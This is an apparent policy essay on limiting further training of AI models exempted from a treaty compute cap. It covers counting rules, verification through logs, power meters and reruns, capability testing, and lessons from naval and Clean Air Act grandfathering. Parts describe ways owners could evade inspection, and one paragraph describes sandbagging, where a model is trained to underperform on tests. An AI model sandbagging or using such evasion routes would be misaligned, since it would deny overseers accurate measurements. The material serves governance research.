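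For an exempt model, it seems best to count every run that starts from its weights, but to let inspectors restore the compute if a hardware fault stopped the run and the owner kept nothing from it. The owner could still have taken answers from the failed model before deleting it, as DeepSeek took answers from R1-Zero, so inspectors would need to check what happened to the outputs as well as the weights.

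### Copies, mergers and enlarged models

All the formulas refer to one old model, but its owner can copy it in minutes. If each copy had its own allowance of 10^23 FLOP, the owner could make ten copies, train each on a different subject, such as programming or chemistry, and send each question to the copy trained on that subject. Every copy would be within the limit, although the owner would have used 10^24 FLOP in total.

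Erben and colleagues would not add up compute across a group of models used in this way, because grouping changes no parameters and, they argue, a group can rarely do much that none of its members could do. This is reasonable when a regulator wants to know whether any single model is dangerous, but it works badly for an allowance, because the ten specialists together have improved in ten subjects. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators might count by developer or "model family" instead of by model, but they leave the details to others. The simplest way to apply this to the single allowance would be to have all of the owner's copies share one total.

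The owner could also merge the copies by combining their weights into one new model. In that case, Erben and colleagues count the compute of the shared base once and add what each copy received separately. The ten merged specialists would have 5 × 10^24 FLOP from before the cutoff and 10^24 FLOP of added compute.

Merging tends to give a worse result than training one model on everything. *MeMo* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model had to learn two sets of material that arrived one after the other. Training on each set separately and merging the results took 48 GPU-hours. Training on the first set and then retraining on both when the second arrived took 72. The merged model's accuracy was 11% to 19% lower than the retrained model's, depending on the larger model it worked with. However, *A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026) finds that merged models are strong starting points for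 further training, so an owner could probably recover some of the loss by training the merged model further. A rule that gave a merged model a fresh allowance would permit this extra training.

Enlarged models are simpler if the treaty treats any model that starts from exempt weights as the old model, however many parameters the owner adds. The treaty would also have to reject a shortcut in the guidance by Erben and colleagues, who would count only the largest model's compute when a developer combines existing models into a mixture of experts, because the combination reuses existing abilities. They acknowledge that developers could use this shortcut to hide compute. With it, an owner who combined the ten specialists would declare 10^23 FLOP of added compute instead of 10^24.

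### Outsiders and open weights

If the old model's weights are public, a single shared allowance is too restrictive, because the first company to run 8 × 10^22 FLOP of RL would use up most of the allowance for everyone else. A separate allowance for each company is too permissive. One company could use its full allowance on the model and publish the result for a second company to train further, and after ten companies the model would have received 10^24 FLOP.

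Casper and colleagues would not count the compute that earlier companies had used. They exempt models that anyone can download because such models already give everyone the same starting point and often come with poor records. The exemption would not cover models the developer itself released in roughly the previous six months, so it couldn't publish a half-finished model and then leave out the compute used to train it. They also treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer. Neither safeguard covers unaffiliated developers who build on each other's published work without an agreement, which is how much of the open-model community operates.

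A better rule for outsiders might count compute along each model's lineage. Each published version would carry a record of the compute it had received since the cutoff, and anyone who trained it further would start from that figure. A company that downloaded a version with 8 × 10^22 FLOP already used would have 2 × 10^22 left. People working separately from the original could each use the full amount, but they couldn't combine their allowances in one model. But the rule depends on honest records, and it would have to ignore very small runs, because tens of thousands of people fine-tune open models. If it ignored runs below 10^22 FLOP, ten runs just under that size could add almost the whole allowance again without being recorded.

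### Records of models and chips

To enforce any of these rules, inspectors would need to know which models existed at the cutoff. They could keep a register with a digital fingerprint of each model's weights, a short code that changes if anybody alters a single parameter. The register would also record the model's size and design, which saved copies from earlier in its training were exempt, and how much compute its developer declared. Koopmanschap and Barten found that seven of the eight proposals they compared included a register of chip locations, but their comparison did not include a register of models among its measures.

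The single allowance has a practical advantage because inspectors wouldn't need to know how much compute the model had received before the cutoff. Rules based on a lifetime total or a fraction of the original compute depend on that figure, and for many models it would be an estimate. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, one based on the hardware used and the other on the model's size and data, and found the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. If the old model's original compute could be either 5 or 7 × 10^24 FLOP, then a third of it could be 1.7 or 2.3 × 10^24. The difference between those two thirds is more than six times the single allowance.

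The same uncertainty affects individual runs. An RL run might come to 8 × 10^22 FLOP by one method and 1.12 × 10^23 by the other, on either side of the limit. Erben and colleagues would use the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two figures), which is 9.5 × 10^22, so the run would be lawful.

Inspectors would also need records of what chips did after the cutoff. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method they call compute accounting. A data centre logs everything its chips do, and inspectors check the log, partly by rerunning some of the declared work. The data centre then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart had large pretraining runs in mind and noted that agreements might later have to cover post-training.

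A small allowance makes this kind of proof much harder, because a busy data centre's logs are unlikely to be complete enough to rule out a forbidden run this small. At the chip speed used in MIRI's estimates, 10^23 FLOP takes about 28,000 chip-hours, or about 0.003% of the 876 million chip-hours that a site with 100,000 chips has in a year. RL uses chips less efficiently and might need ten times as many hours, but that is still only about 0.03%.

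Larsen and Dean designed a more detailed log for their plan to limit companies' research compute. Each entry would record the chip-hours used and the user. When the company runs a model for customers or for its own staff, the entry would also record which model it was and whether the output feeds into training. Recording where the output goes would help inspectors find cases where the company trained on answers it had given to customers. Larsen and Dean think that, with additional safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if the company tried to mislead them. That may be accurate enough to check what share of a company's compute goes to research, but 6% of the large site's chip-hours would allow almost two hundred hidden RL runs of 10^23 FLOP, even at the slower speed.

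Inspectors would therefore have to look at the work itself as well as the totals. Some access of this kind may be coming. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. A treaty would need the same access from every owner of an exempt model, including those in rival countries.

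### Why RL resembles ordinary use

Inspectors could detect pretraining partly from its electricity use. The chips compute together, which takes a lot of power, then exchange results, which takes less, and repeat this cycle about once a second. When a model serves customers, requests arrive and finish at different times, so power use has no regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a detector on simulated data and found that a simple power meter could pick out at least 96% of training runs when the operator wasn't trying to hide them. Operators could hide the rhythm, but in small tests this took roughly two to four times as much compute for the same result. The researchers have not yet tried the detector on a real data centre.

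RL has less of this rhythm. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), most of the running time goes into generating attempts. During generation the chips do essentially what they do for a customer, which is to process questions and produce answers of different lengths. The weight updates that look like training take up only part of the time and may happen on other chips. An RL run would therefore probably be much harder to identify than pretraining with a meter on the building. Kimpson and colleagues simulated pretraining, fine-tuning and ordinary use, but not RL, so their results don't show how much harder.

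Limits on network speed have a similar weakness. Scher and Thiergart think it is promising to restrict how much data can move between groups of chips, so that text gets through easily but the much heavier traffic of large-scale training does not. In RL, this would hinder the weight updates more than the text generation.

Unlike ordinary use, RL keeps changing the weights, and inspectors could check for this by rerunning a sample of the answers with the registered weights. If the weights had changed, the results wouldn't match. This seems a better test than measuring power or network traffic, but Scher and Thiergart note that it requires a computing site that both sides trust with their secrets, which they call a tall order. It also can't catch an owner who saves answers from the unchanged model for later training. To catch that, inspectors would have to rely on the logs and check the training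 data of every declared run.

### Testing capability as well

Even a perfect count of training compute would be a poor guide to what the old model had become able to do, because the gain from a given amount of RL depends heavily on the tasks and the method. A treaty could therefore let the owner use the training allowance only while the model stayed below agreed scores on tests of dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or speeding up AI research. These tests would detect a small training run that had a large effect, and could also reveal gains from better prompts and tools, which no limit on training compute covers.

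The usual reply is that nobody can test a capability until the model has it, and by then somebody could copy or steal the weights. This argument is strong when a developer trains a new model from scratch.

It is weaker for a grandfathered model. Inspectors can test the model at the cutoff, before further training, and again after each small step. For example, the owner could split an RL run of 8 × 10^22 FLOP into four parts, with tests between them. Dalrymple wanted inspectors to test for dangerous abilities at several points during large runs, to have the power to pause a run, and to have a fixed share of its compute set aside for oversight.

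Forecasts could help too. In the largest public study of RL, results from the first half of a long run closely predicted the second half. Kaplan says loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, so it might be useful for continued pretraining, though it doesn't capture gains from RL. Erben and colleagues mention a proposal to have developers predict test results before a full run, so that a regulator can impose stricter conditions on those who predict badly. An owner who expected a small improvement and got a large one would then have to stop training and explain the difference.

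Erben and colleagues point out that test scores depend on how the tester words the questions, that most tests cover narrow subjects, and that a poor result may only mean nobody asked in the right way. Developers can also train a model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. An owner subject to a fixed ceiling would always benefit from low scores. If the ceiling were instead a certain number of points above the model's score at the cutoff, the owner would want that first score to be high, to leave more room for improvement, and later scores to be low.

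These faults are reasons to keep the compute limit alongside the tests, since inspectors can check a planned run's size before it starts. But if a test after the third part of a run finds a dangerous ability, the owner has to delete the new weights and go back to an earlier version, and proving that no copy remains is very hard. Casper and colleagues argue for separate limits on cost and compute because each can catch what the other misses, and the same argument applies to compute and capability.

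## Earlier limits on upgrading exempted warships and power plants

Governments have had to limit upgrades to exempt assets before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let five navies keep old battleships while largely stopping them from building new ones, and the US Clean Air Act let old power plants run without the pollution controls it required of new plants. In both cases the owners soon began upgrading the exempt ships and plants, and governments argued for years over which upgrades the exemption allowed.

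### The reconstruction clause

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington treaty to end a race in capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (Foreign Office, 1924) lists by name every capital ship each power could keep: 22 for Britain, 18 for the United States and 10 for each of the others. Most new construction had to wait ten years, and no new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches in calibre. Britain's *Hood* is the closest match to a grandfathered model because, at 41,200 tons, it was already over the size limit.

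Navies could rebuild a listed ship only to protect it against aircraft and submarines. They could thicken its decks and add bulges, which are compartments along the sides of the hull that absorb the blast of a torpedo. These changes could add no more than 3,000 tons to the ship's displacement (its weight). With a few exceptions, navies could not change the side armour, or the number, calibre or general type of mounting of the main guns.

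The naval clause therefore limited both the purpose and the size of the work, and named the features that had to stay unchanged. It also seems to have given each ship a single allowance, so a navy couldn't get another 3,000 tons by splitting the work between two refits. The draft by Scher and colleagues limits each training run but not the total across runs.

For a 27,500-ton ship, 3,000 tons was an 11% increase. In 1930 the US Navy Department planned to modernise eight more battleships and add about 3,000 tons to each, according to Papers Past's *American Navy*, a news report of the time. The total of about 24,000 tons was more than the displacement of the *Florida*, one of the older ships on the American list.

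France and Italy got better terms than the others. Within the same 3,000 tons, they could also thicken their ships' armour and fit larger guns, up to 16 inches. Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy* explains that all their surviving capital ships dated from before the Battle of Jutland in 1916, which had changed how navies designed battleships. Britain could finish its suspended work on the armour of the *Renown*. Negotiators of an AI treaty would probably face similar requests from a country whose exempt models were weaker than its rivals' or from a company with a half-finished training run.

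### What navies improved anyway

Through most of the 1920s, navies mostly limited their upgrades to protective work. The British government told Parliament that since 1918 it had modernised eleven battleships and battlecruisers and was working on a twelfth (Hansard, 1931). The main changes were bulges, more anti-aircraft guns on some ships, and better bridges and living quarters. The work cost about £2.87 million in total, or roughly £240,000 a ship.

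Japan rebuilt its four *Kongo*-class battlecruisers in the same period. They gained armour but not engine power, so they became slower. *Kongo* reached 27.5 knots on her trials in 1913, but according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, her speed fell to 25.9 knots after a rebuild that added about 4,000 tons of armour. The treaty did not limit speed, but its ban on work for any other purpose had much the same effect as a speed limit.

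The wording still left room for argument. *Kongo* received new boilers in that first rebuild, and the US Navy converted coal-burning battleships to oil, insisting that this was not reconstruction. Bulges that qualified as torpedo defence could also help a ship sail further. The US Navy planned to store fuel oil in its new bulges, and this fuel didn't count towards a ship's tonnage because the treaty's standard measure of displacement excluded it.

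The longest dispute was over gun range. A ship's guns shoot further if the crew can raise the barrels higher, but the clause didn't mention elevation. In March 1923, Congress voted $6.5 million to increase the elevation of the guns on thirteen old battleships and strengthen the ships' protection, after the navy reported that Britain had already raised the elevation of its own guns. Britain denied this the next day, and later argued that the American plan would be illegal reconstruction. Japan disagreed with Britain, according to a Reuter report of January 1925 in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. The US Secretary of State thought the work lawful but feared it would restart the arms race. The navy postponed the work, and in the summer of 1927 the guns still could not rise above 15 degrees.

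Better information might have prevented much of this. The treaty required each power to report the dimensions of its new ships, but not its work on old ones, and it provided no inspectors. The United States nearly upgraded its fleet in response to an upgrade that Britain said had never happened.

Gunnery could also improve without any change to the guns. Aircraft could spot where shells fell, so crews could aim at targets too distant to see from the ship. The treaty didn't limit spotting by aircraft or the instruments that crews used to aim. The equivalent for an AI model is better tools and prompts.

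In 1930, a conference in London extended the ban on new battleships to the end of 1936. Osprey Publishing reports that the powers also agreed informally to allow more extensive modernisation of old ships. Japan then rebuilt its battleships far more radically. *Kongo* began a second reconstruction in 1935 and received engines of 136,000 horsepower, more than double its designed power. When the work finished in 1937, after the treaty had lapsed, the ship had a top speed of 30.5 knots and a displacement of 31,720 tons. That was 4,220 tons above the figure in the treaty, although the two figures may not be strictly comparable, because the treaty kept each navy's own ratings for ships on the 1922 list.

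The clause worked fairly well for about eight years, mainly because it named the features that mattered most. It weakened once the powers extended the ban on replacements, which left every navy more dependent on ageing ships. Even then, the original designs limited what Japan could achieve. Osprey Publishing doubts how much the extra armour and bulges improved the ships' defences. An old base model may similarly limit its owner, since RL improves reasoning much more than general knowledge.

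### Modified power plants under the Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act's test is based on the effect of a change instead of its purpose. In 1970, Congress required new power plants to use the best available pollution controls. It exempted existing plants, but an owner who "modified" an old plant had to meet the standards for new ones. In 1977, Congress added New Source Review, which requires an owner to get a permit before building or significantly modifying a plant. Gremillion (2007) notes in *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy Corporation* that the 1977 rules continued to favor older facilities.

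The Act defines a modification as "any physical change" to a plant, or change in its method of operation, that increases the pollution it emits. Taken literally, this could cover almost any repair that lets a plant run more. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces the Act, has therefore excluded routine maintenance, repair and replacement from the start. For decades it judged each case separately, based on the nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost of the work. This was flexible, but owners couldn't always tell in advance whether a project needed a permit.

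In 2003, the EPA tried to replace this judgement with a number. An owner could replace any component with an equivalent one, without review, if the new component cost no more than 20% of the cost of replacing the whole unit. The work could not change the unit's basic design or break any other emission limit. The owner of a generating unit that would cost $500 million to replace could spend $100 million on a component without a permit, even if the unit then ran and polluted more. The 20% limit applied to each replacement, so an owner could in principle renew most of a unit in five steps. The MIRI draft has the same weakness because its limit applies to each training run.

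The rule never took effect. In *State of New York v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a federal appeals court in Washington struck it down because Congress had written "any physical change", and the judges read "any" literally. They pointed out that the EPA's reading would let plants operating below their emission limits pollute much more without government review, under a law meant to limit pollution. The court accepted only narrow exceptions, such as for trivial increases. A year earlier, it had ruled that even projects to control pollution are physical changes. By the same reasoning, safety training for AI models would not be automatically exempt, since it can also make a model more capable.

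The 20% rule resembles the proposals to regulate later training only if it uses more than 15% or one third of a model's original compute. All three thresholds are based on how much the owner puts into a change, although the harm depends on the effect of the change. An inexpensive part can let a broken boiler run all year, and a small amount of reinforcement learning can change a model substantially.

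### Hourly and annual emissions

A test based on effects still needs a unit of measurement. *Bringing New Source Review Back*, Rabinowitsh's case note on *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy*, describes a dispute that depended on which unit was chosen. Duke Energy ran 30 coal-fired generating units in the Carolinas that had started operating between 1940 and 1975. By the late 1980s many of them were often or always out of service, and a company representative told regulators that owners had historically scrapped generating units in that condition.

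Between 1988 and 2000, Duke instead replaced or redesigned 29 sets of steel boiler tubes. In many cases the new tubes cost several times the original price of the whole generating unit, though decades of inflation would account for some of that. The work didn't raise a unit's hourly emissions, but it let the units run for more hours a day, so their yearly emissions would rise.

Suppose a unit emits one ton of sulphur dioxide an hour and breaks down so often that it runs for only 4,000 hours a year. If a repair lets it run for 7,000 hours, its annual emissions rise from 4,000 tons to 7,000, even though its hourly emissions stay the same.

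Duke argued that only the hourly rate counted, because the EPA had used that test in its 1975 regulations for the earlier standards. But the EPA had adopted an annual test for New Source Review in 1980. In 2007, the Supreme Court held that the agency could use different tests for the two programmes, since both tests fitted the Act's wording. Rabinowitsh regards the decision as closing part of a loophole that Congress had left open for decades.

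Drafters of a compute cap face a similar choice between limiting the compute in each training run and limiting the cumulative total. They also have to consider how much a model is used. A grandfathered model whose answers have not improved can still do much more harm if its owner runs ten times as many copies, and neither way of counting training compute would measure that increase.

### Whether the exemption kept old plants running

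Congress expected plants from this period to close after about forty years. *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (Nash and Revesz, 2007) explains why many owners had reason to keep them open. New plants have to pay for pollution controls and exempt ones don't, so an exempt plant is worth more than it would be without the regulation. This advantage grows if the owner can modernise the plant and keep the exemption.

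The EPA defended its looser policy after 2002 as good for the environment, since owners could make improvements they would otherwise have avoided for fear of needing a permit. Nash and Revesz accept that this happens, but argue that the policy also discourages other desirable modernisation. An owner who can cheaply patch an old plant presumably has less reason to replace it with a clean one. Nash and Revesz conclude that exemptions without significant limits create bad incentives and that fairness does not justify them.

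Coal's share of American electricity fits their account but doesn't prove it, because fuel prices and demand also affect that share. Rabinowitsh reports that coal supplied 53% in the 1980s, 51% a decade later and 49% in 2006. Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Still Your Grandfather’s Boiler*, using data they assembled on each state's own sulphur dioxide rules. The federal exemption is worth less to the owner of an old boiler where state rules are already strict, so the data help to separate its effect from other reasons for keeping a boiler. They found that treating new and old boilers differently made the exempt ones less likely to retire.

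For *Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994* (2021), Clay, Jha and colleagues collected records on nearly every U.S. fossil-fuel plant, partly because utilities had begun to adjust before the 1970 law passed. A study that began in 1970 would use plants that had already adjusted as its baseline.

Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, note that exempting old plants can increase pollution in the short run if owners keep dirty plants longer or run them harder. They also studied whether owners invested less in old plants for fear that modifying them would end the exemption. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* reports some evidence that the risk of enforcement reduced capital spending, but no discernible effect on operations.

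Lower investment was a possible drawback for power plants, because new equipment can make a plant cleaner and more efficient. A compute cap would aim to reduce investment in exempt models, so the same finding is mildly encouraging. It suggests that owners respond to a limit on upgrades even when its exact meaning is disputed.

### What carries over to AI models

Owners improve whatever a limit doesn't measure. Navies limited to 3,000 extra tons still had spotter aircraft and better aiming instruments, and Duke ran its boilers for more hours at the same hourly emissions rate. An owner with a limited FLOP allowance would look for better data, RL methods and tools. The naval clause partly addressed this problem by banning specific changes. An AI treaty could prohibit certain kinds of training on exempt models, such as RL on cyberattacks or AI research, however little compute they used. Inspectors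 would then have to read the training tasks, and general programming training could still make a model better at both cyberattacks and AI research.

A treaty could follow the Clean Air Act's definition and cover any training that makes an exempt model more capable, except for trivial gains. This would fit the purpose of the cap better than a limit based on any percentage of compute. But tests of a model's capabilities are far less reliable than measurements of the sulphur dioxide leaving a chimney, so the treaty would also need a compute limit.

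The exemption would probably become more valuable over time, as it did for old coal plants. If nobody may train a new model above the cap, the existing ones cannot be replaced, and the right to improve them becomes more valuable as better methods appear. Their owners would also have little reason to switch to smaller models trained under the treaty's supervision, even if those were safer. The naval powers faced similar pressure to improve ships they could not replace when they extended the building ban in 1930, and they responded by allowing more upgrades.

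Unlike the Clean Air Act, the Washington treaty set a timetable for ending its exemption. For most of the old ships, it listed the year in which they were to be scrapped, generally when they were about twenty years old. Congress only assumed that old power plants would close. An AI treaty could give each exempt model a retirement date, which would make upgrades less worthwhile as the date approached. This could work for models that companies keep on their own servers, but not for those whose weights are already public.

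### Where the comparison fails

The Washington treaty listed 70 ships, and no navy could turn one into ten, whereas the owner of an AI model can copy it at will. The treaty also banned the transfer of warships to other navies, which would have been hard to do in secret. Somebody who stole a model's weights would leave the original in place, so the theft could go unnoticed.

Ships and boilers wear out, which limits how long owners can use them and is why regulators had to permit repairs. A model's weights do not wear out, so a model that works at the cutoff will give equally good answers decades later if its owner has hardware to run it. A treaty therefore can't rely on age to retire it.

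One legal question is simpler for AI models than for power plants. Much of the power plant litigation concerned whether an owner was merely replacing a worn part with an equivalent one. Training has no real counterpart to such a replacement, because any training that matters changes the model. Regulators could therefore treat every change to the weights as a modification and decide separately which to permit for safety or to update the model's knowledge.

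The greatest difference between these cases and AI models is speed. Japan's reconstruction of the battleships *Fuso* and *Yamashiro* lasted from 1930 to 1935, and the Washington treaty scheduled a conference on technical developments only after eight years. Duke began replacing boiler tubes in 1988, the EPA took action in 2000, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2007. DeepSeek took about five months to greatly improve V3 at software repair. If a court took seven years to decide whether such an upgrade was lawful, the owner would have retrained the model many times by then, so inspectors would have to settle the question before training began.

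## Whether the exemption rewards training before the cutoff

A cap that exempts models trained before a cutoff gives developers a reason to train models before that date. A company with enough chips can train a model past a low cap in an afternoon, and may do so mainly to obtain the exemption. Navies could not add battleships to an exempt list this quickly, because battleships took years to build.

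The exemption can reward training before the cutoff in two ways. The entry reward is what a developer gains by having an exempt model at the cutoff instead of none. The marginal reward is what a developer who will have an exempt model anyway gains by using more compute to train it before the cutoff. Generous rules on later training raise the entry reward, because the exempt model can then become much better than anything a newcomer is allowed to build. But the same rules can lower the marginal reward, because the owner can finish training after the cutoff.

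### An illustration with the scaling law

The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of the two rewards. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a newcomer who spends the whole budget on a model of the best size (about 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens) reaches a loss of 1.960. The 290-billion-parameter example model, trained with 10^25 FLOP before the cutoff, starts at 1.912. The table shows what happens when its owner may add more compute.

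| Added compute allowed | Exempt model's loss | Lead over the newcomer | Gain from doubling compute before the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.912 | 0.048 | 0.011 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 1.911 | 0.048 | 0.011 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1.902 | 0.058 | 0.006 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.886 | 0.074 | 0.004 |

The last column compares the example model with a 410-billion-parameter model that used twice as much compute before the cutoff and receives the same amount of added compute afterwards. These figures are illustrative.

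If the exempt model gets no further training after the cutoff, a newcomer would need ten times the cap to match it. If the owner may add 10^26 FLOP, the newcomer would need about sixty times the cap, but the owner's gain from having doubled the compute used before the cutoff would be almost two-thirds smaller than with no further training. An allowance of 10^23 FLOP has no noticeable effect on either the compute a newcomer needs or the gain from doubling.

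The 0.004 that remains in the bottom row comes entirely from the extra parameters. Each token takes more compute in a larger model, so the doubled model is trained on less text overall. This suggests a strategy that takes less compute before the cutoff, which is to start a very large model by then and leave most of its training for later.

| Compute before the cutoff | Parameters | Loss at the cutoff | Loss after another 10^26 FLOP |
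|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 290 billion | 1.912 | 1.886 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 960 billion | 1.919 | 1.879 |
| Just over 10^24 FLOP | 920 billion | 2.009 | 1.880 |

At the cutoff, the 960-billion-parameter model has been trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter and is slightly worse than the smaller one. After the later training it is 0.007 better, a bigger gain than doubling the compute would have given. The model in the bottom row is barely over the cap at the cutoff and worse than what a newcomer could legally build, but it still finishes within 0.001 of the best result. MIRI estimates that 10^24 FLOP costs about $1 million, so its developer would have gained the right to train a 10^26 FLOP model very cheaply, though the engineering and the chips needed to hold so many parameters would cost more.

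### What the formula leaves out

Pretraining loss doesn't measure the gains from RL, which may be the most valuable use of a small compute allowance. The RL that produced R1-Zero probably took less than 10^23 FLOP. An exempt model's lead in useful ability could therefore grow a good deal even if the allowance leaves its lead in pretraining loss at 0.048.

RL could also reverse the result for the marginal reward. Pretraining after the cutoff replaces pretraining before it, but RL builds on the earlier pretraining. Khatri and colleagues found that RL reaches a higher performance ceiling in a larger model. If a treaty froze pretraining and left RL unrestricted, the base model a developer had at the cutoff would limit everything the developer could do later, so each extra FLOP spent on that model would be worth more. This effect would be weaker if existing base models are good enough for very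 large post-training gains, as Larsen and colleagues think plausible.

Algorithmic progress shortens an exempt model's lead. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a newcomer limited to 10^24 FLOP would match an exempt model that had no further training after about two years, and one trained with another 10^26 FLOP after nearly four. This assumes that the exempt model gains nothing from the better methods. The MIRI draft would restrict research on training methods, which would slow the newcomer's progress. The restriction is sensible for other reasons, but it would also keep an exempt model valuable for longer.

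The threefold rate may also overstate the newcomer's progress. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, many past improvements in pretraining lowered loss by more when developers used more compute. A newcomer capped at 10^24 FLOP would gain less from such methods than the frontier trend suggests. The owner of an exempt model with a large allowance might gain more, if the methods worked on an already trained model.

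The formula also leaves out competition between developers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a full race. When the firms are equally capable, both pause if they are not too far above a safety threshold, and both race if they are further above it. A fixed cutoff would presumably make such a pause harder to maintain, because a firm that broke it shortly before the cutoff could gain a lead that its rival would never be allowed to close.

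### What each counting rule encourages

Let P be the compute a model receives before the cutoff, A the compute its owner may add later, and V the value of the result. If A is fixed, one more FLOP before the cutoff is worth ∂V/∂P, the rate at which value rises with earlier compute. If the allowance is a fraction f of P, the same FLOP is worth:

∂V/∂P + f × ∂V/∂A

The second term is there because every FLOP before the cutoff also buys f FLOP afterwards.

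A general cap on each run, with no limit on total compute, would lead developers to start large models before the cutoff and train them just enough to qualify (the strategy in the second table). Many organisations could afford this, so the number of exempt models might rise sharply. The MIRI draft also sets no total limit, but its limit per run is so small that adding 10^26 FLOP would take a thousand runs of the largest permitted size, each requiring approval. A developer who doubted that inspectors would keep approving runs would do more of the training before the cutoff.

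Under a fraction rule, a larger original run both improves the model and increases the amount of later training allowed. If the fraction is one third, doubling the example model's earlier compute lowers its final loss by 0.010, almost as much as when no later training is allowed. If the allowance instead stayed at its size before the doubling, the reduction would be 0.009. This difference is small, but under the fraction rule the doubling also allows another 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of later training, enough for more than forty RL runs as large as the highest chip-hour estimate for R1-Zero. A developer might even spend the last weeks before the cutoff retraining a model on old text, which would improve the model little but raise its allowance.

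A small, fixed allowance adds little to either reward in the formula, so it is the safest of the rules that permit any training. Developers would still want to finish good models before the cutoff, because they could keep using them. But 10^23 FLOP of RL is enough for a large improvement in reasoning, so the allowance would have to be smaller than that to keep the entry reward low. The allowance should also go to each company instead of each model. Otherwise a developer could train ten models just over the cap before the cutoff and receive ten allowances, even if all copies of a model had to share one.

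If a treaty counts a model's whole ancestry, it forbids both later training and distillation, so neither gives anyone a reason to train before the cutoff. The owner still keeps the right to run the finished model and the 0.048 lead over newcomers. A lifetime total also forbids later training, but it lets the owner use the old model as a teacher, which is another reason to train one before the cutoff.

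Under a low cap, the leading companies already have models that would be exempt, so they would race only to train a better one. A company or government without such a model would race mainly to get one. Allowing unrestricted continued training of exempt models would therefore tempt these outsiders most, while strictly limiting it would push established companies to finish their largest runs before the cutoff.

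A rule that lowers the marginal reward for training before the cutoff isn't necessarily better. In the illustration, the developer with free later training has less reason to double a run of 10^25 FLOP, but only because it may use ten times that amount after the cutoff. The cap then postpones the training instead of preventing it. A drafter worried about dangerous capabilities might accept some additional racing before the cutoff to get a firm limit afterwards.

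### Existing commercial competition

One objection is that competition already makes developers go as fast as they can, so an exemption can't make them go faster. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among AI companies that progress may need to slow, and a shared belief that no company can risk slowing down alone.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the speed of frontier AI development comes from competition. The paper models three companies during the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months if the companies race and 69 months under a common rule on research compute. Gan separates two causes of racing, which are that each company wants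 to win the market and that each bears only part of the danger its speed creates for everyone. Competition for the market explains 65% of the extra risk from racing if a full-speed race has a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% if the chance is 25%. Each percentage is an average over the two orders in which the causes can be removed from the model.

This supports the first half of the objection, that strong commercial pressure exists without any cap. The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look, because Gan set the strength of the contest to make companies race at the speed assumed at the start.

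Companies seem able to go faster, contrary to the second half of the objection. In Gan's model, racing companies put half of their compute into research, so they could put in more. Real companies have some choice too, since Anthropic chose to delay a run and could have chosen not to. No existing agreement prevents companies from speeding up. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but according to Gan it covers safety controls and audits, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

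An exemption also makes a training run worth more if it finishes the day before the cutoff than the day after, and this extra value doesn't depend on current customers. Without a cap, a company that finishes slightly late loses some sales but can try again, since a rival can overtake the best model within months. With a cap, it may never be allowed to train a model of that size.

An exemption based on what each company owns at the cutoff is especially hard on companies that slow down voluntarily. If a cutoff fell during Anthropic's delay, the company would enter the agreement without its newest model, while rivals that hadn't waited would keep theirs. Gan finds that one company's restraint reduces risk much less than a common rule would, since rivals only partly match it. The exemption would give them another reason not to slow down.

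### Limits on chips and power

A second objection is that developers cannot greatly increase training at short notice, because data centres and power connections take years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes in its extrapolation that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of chips adds a year to the time needed to expand it. A developer that learned of a cutoff a year in advance could probably do little to increase the number of chips it would own by then.

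A company could still use its existing chips differently. Epoch AI notes that the lead-time problem applies mainly to the total stock of chips. Frontier companies might still increase the compute in their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. In an example by Larsen and Dean, a company with no limits on its research uses 66% of its compute to make models more capable. Final training runs usually take a minority of such research compute, so a company could more than double its largest run by suspending experiments for a few months. It would lose little if the agreement was about to restrict those experiments anyway.

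Moving compute in this way speeds up research much less than it enlarges a single run. By Gan's formula, a company that stopped serving customers and raised its research share from 50% to 95% would shorten the 18-month period only to about 14.6 months. But an exemption depends on what a company has trained by a certain date, and a run's compute grows in proportion to the chips assigned to it.

Chips are hardly a constraint under a low cap. At the speed in MIRI's estimates, a site with 100,000 H100-class chips reaches 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, 10^25 in about 28 hours and 10^26 in under twelve days. The same site would need almost four months to reach a cap of 10^27 FLOP, so the objection is a serious one at that level, although the exemption matters least under a cap that high.

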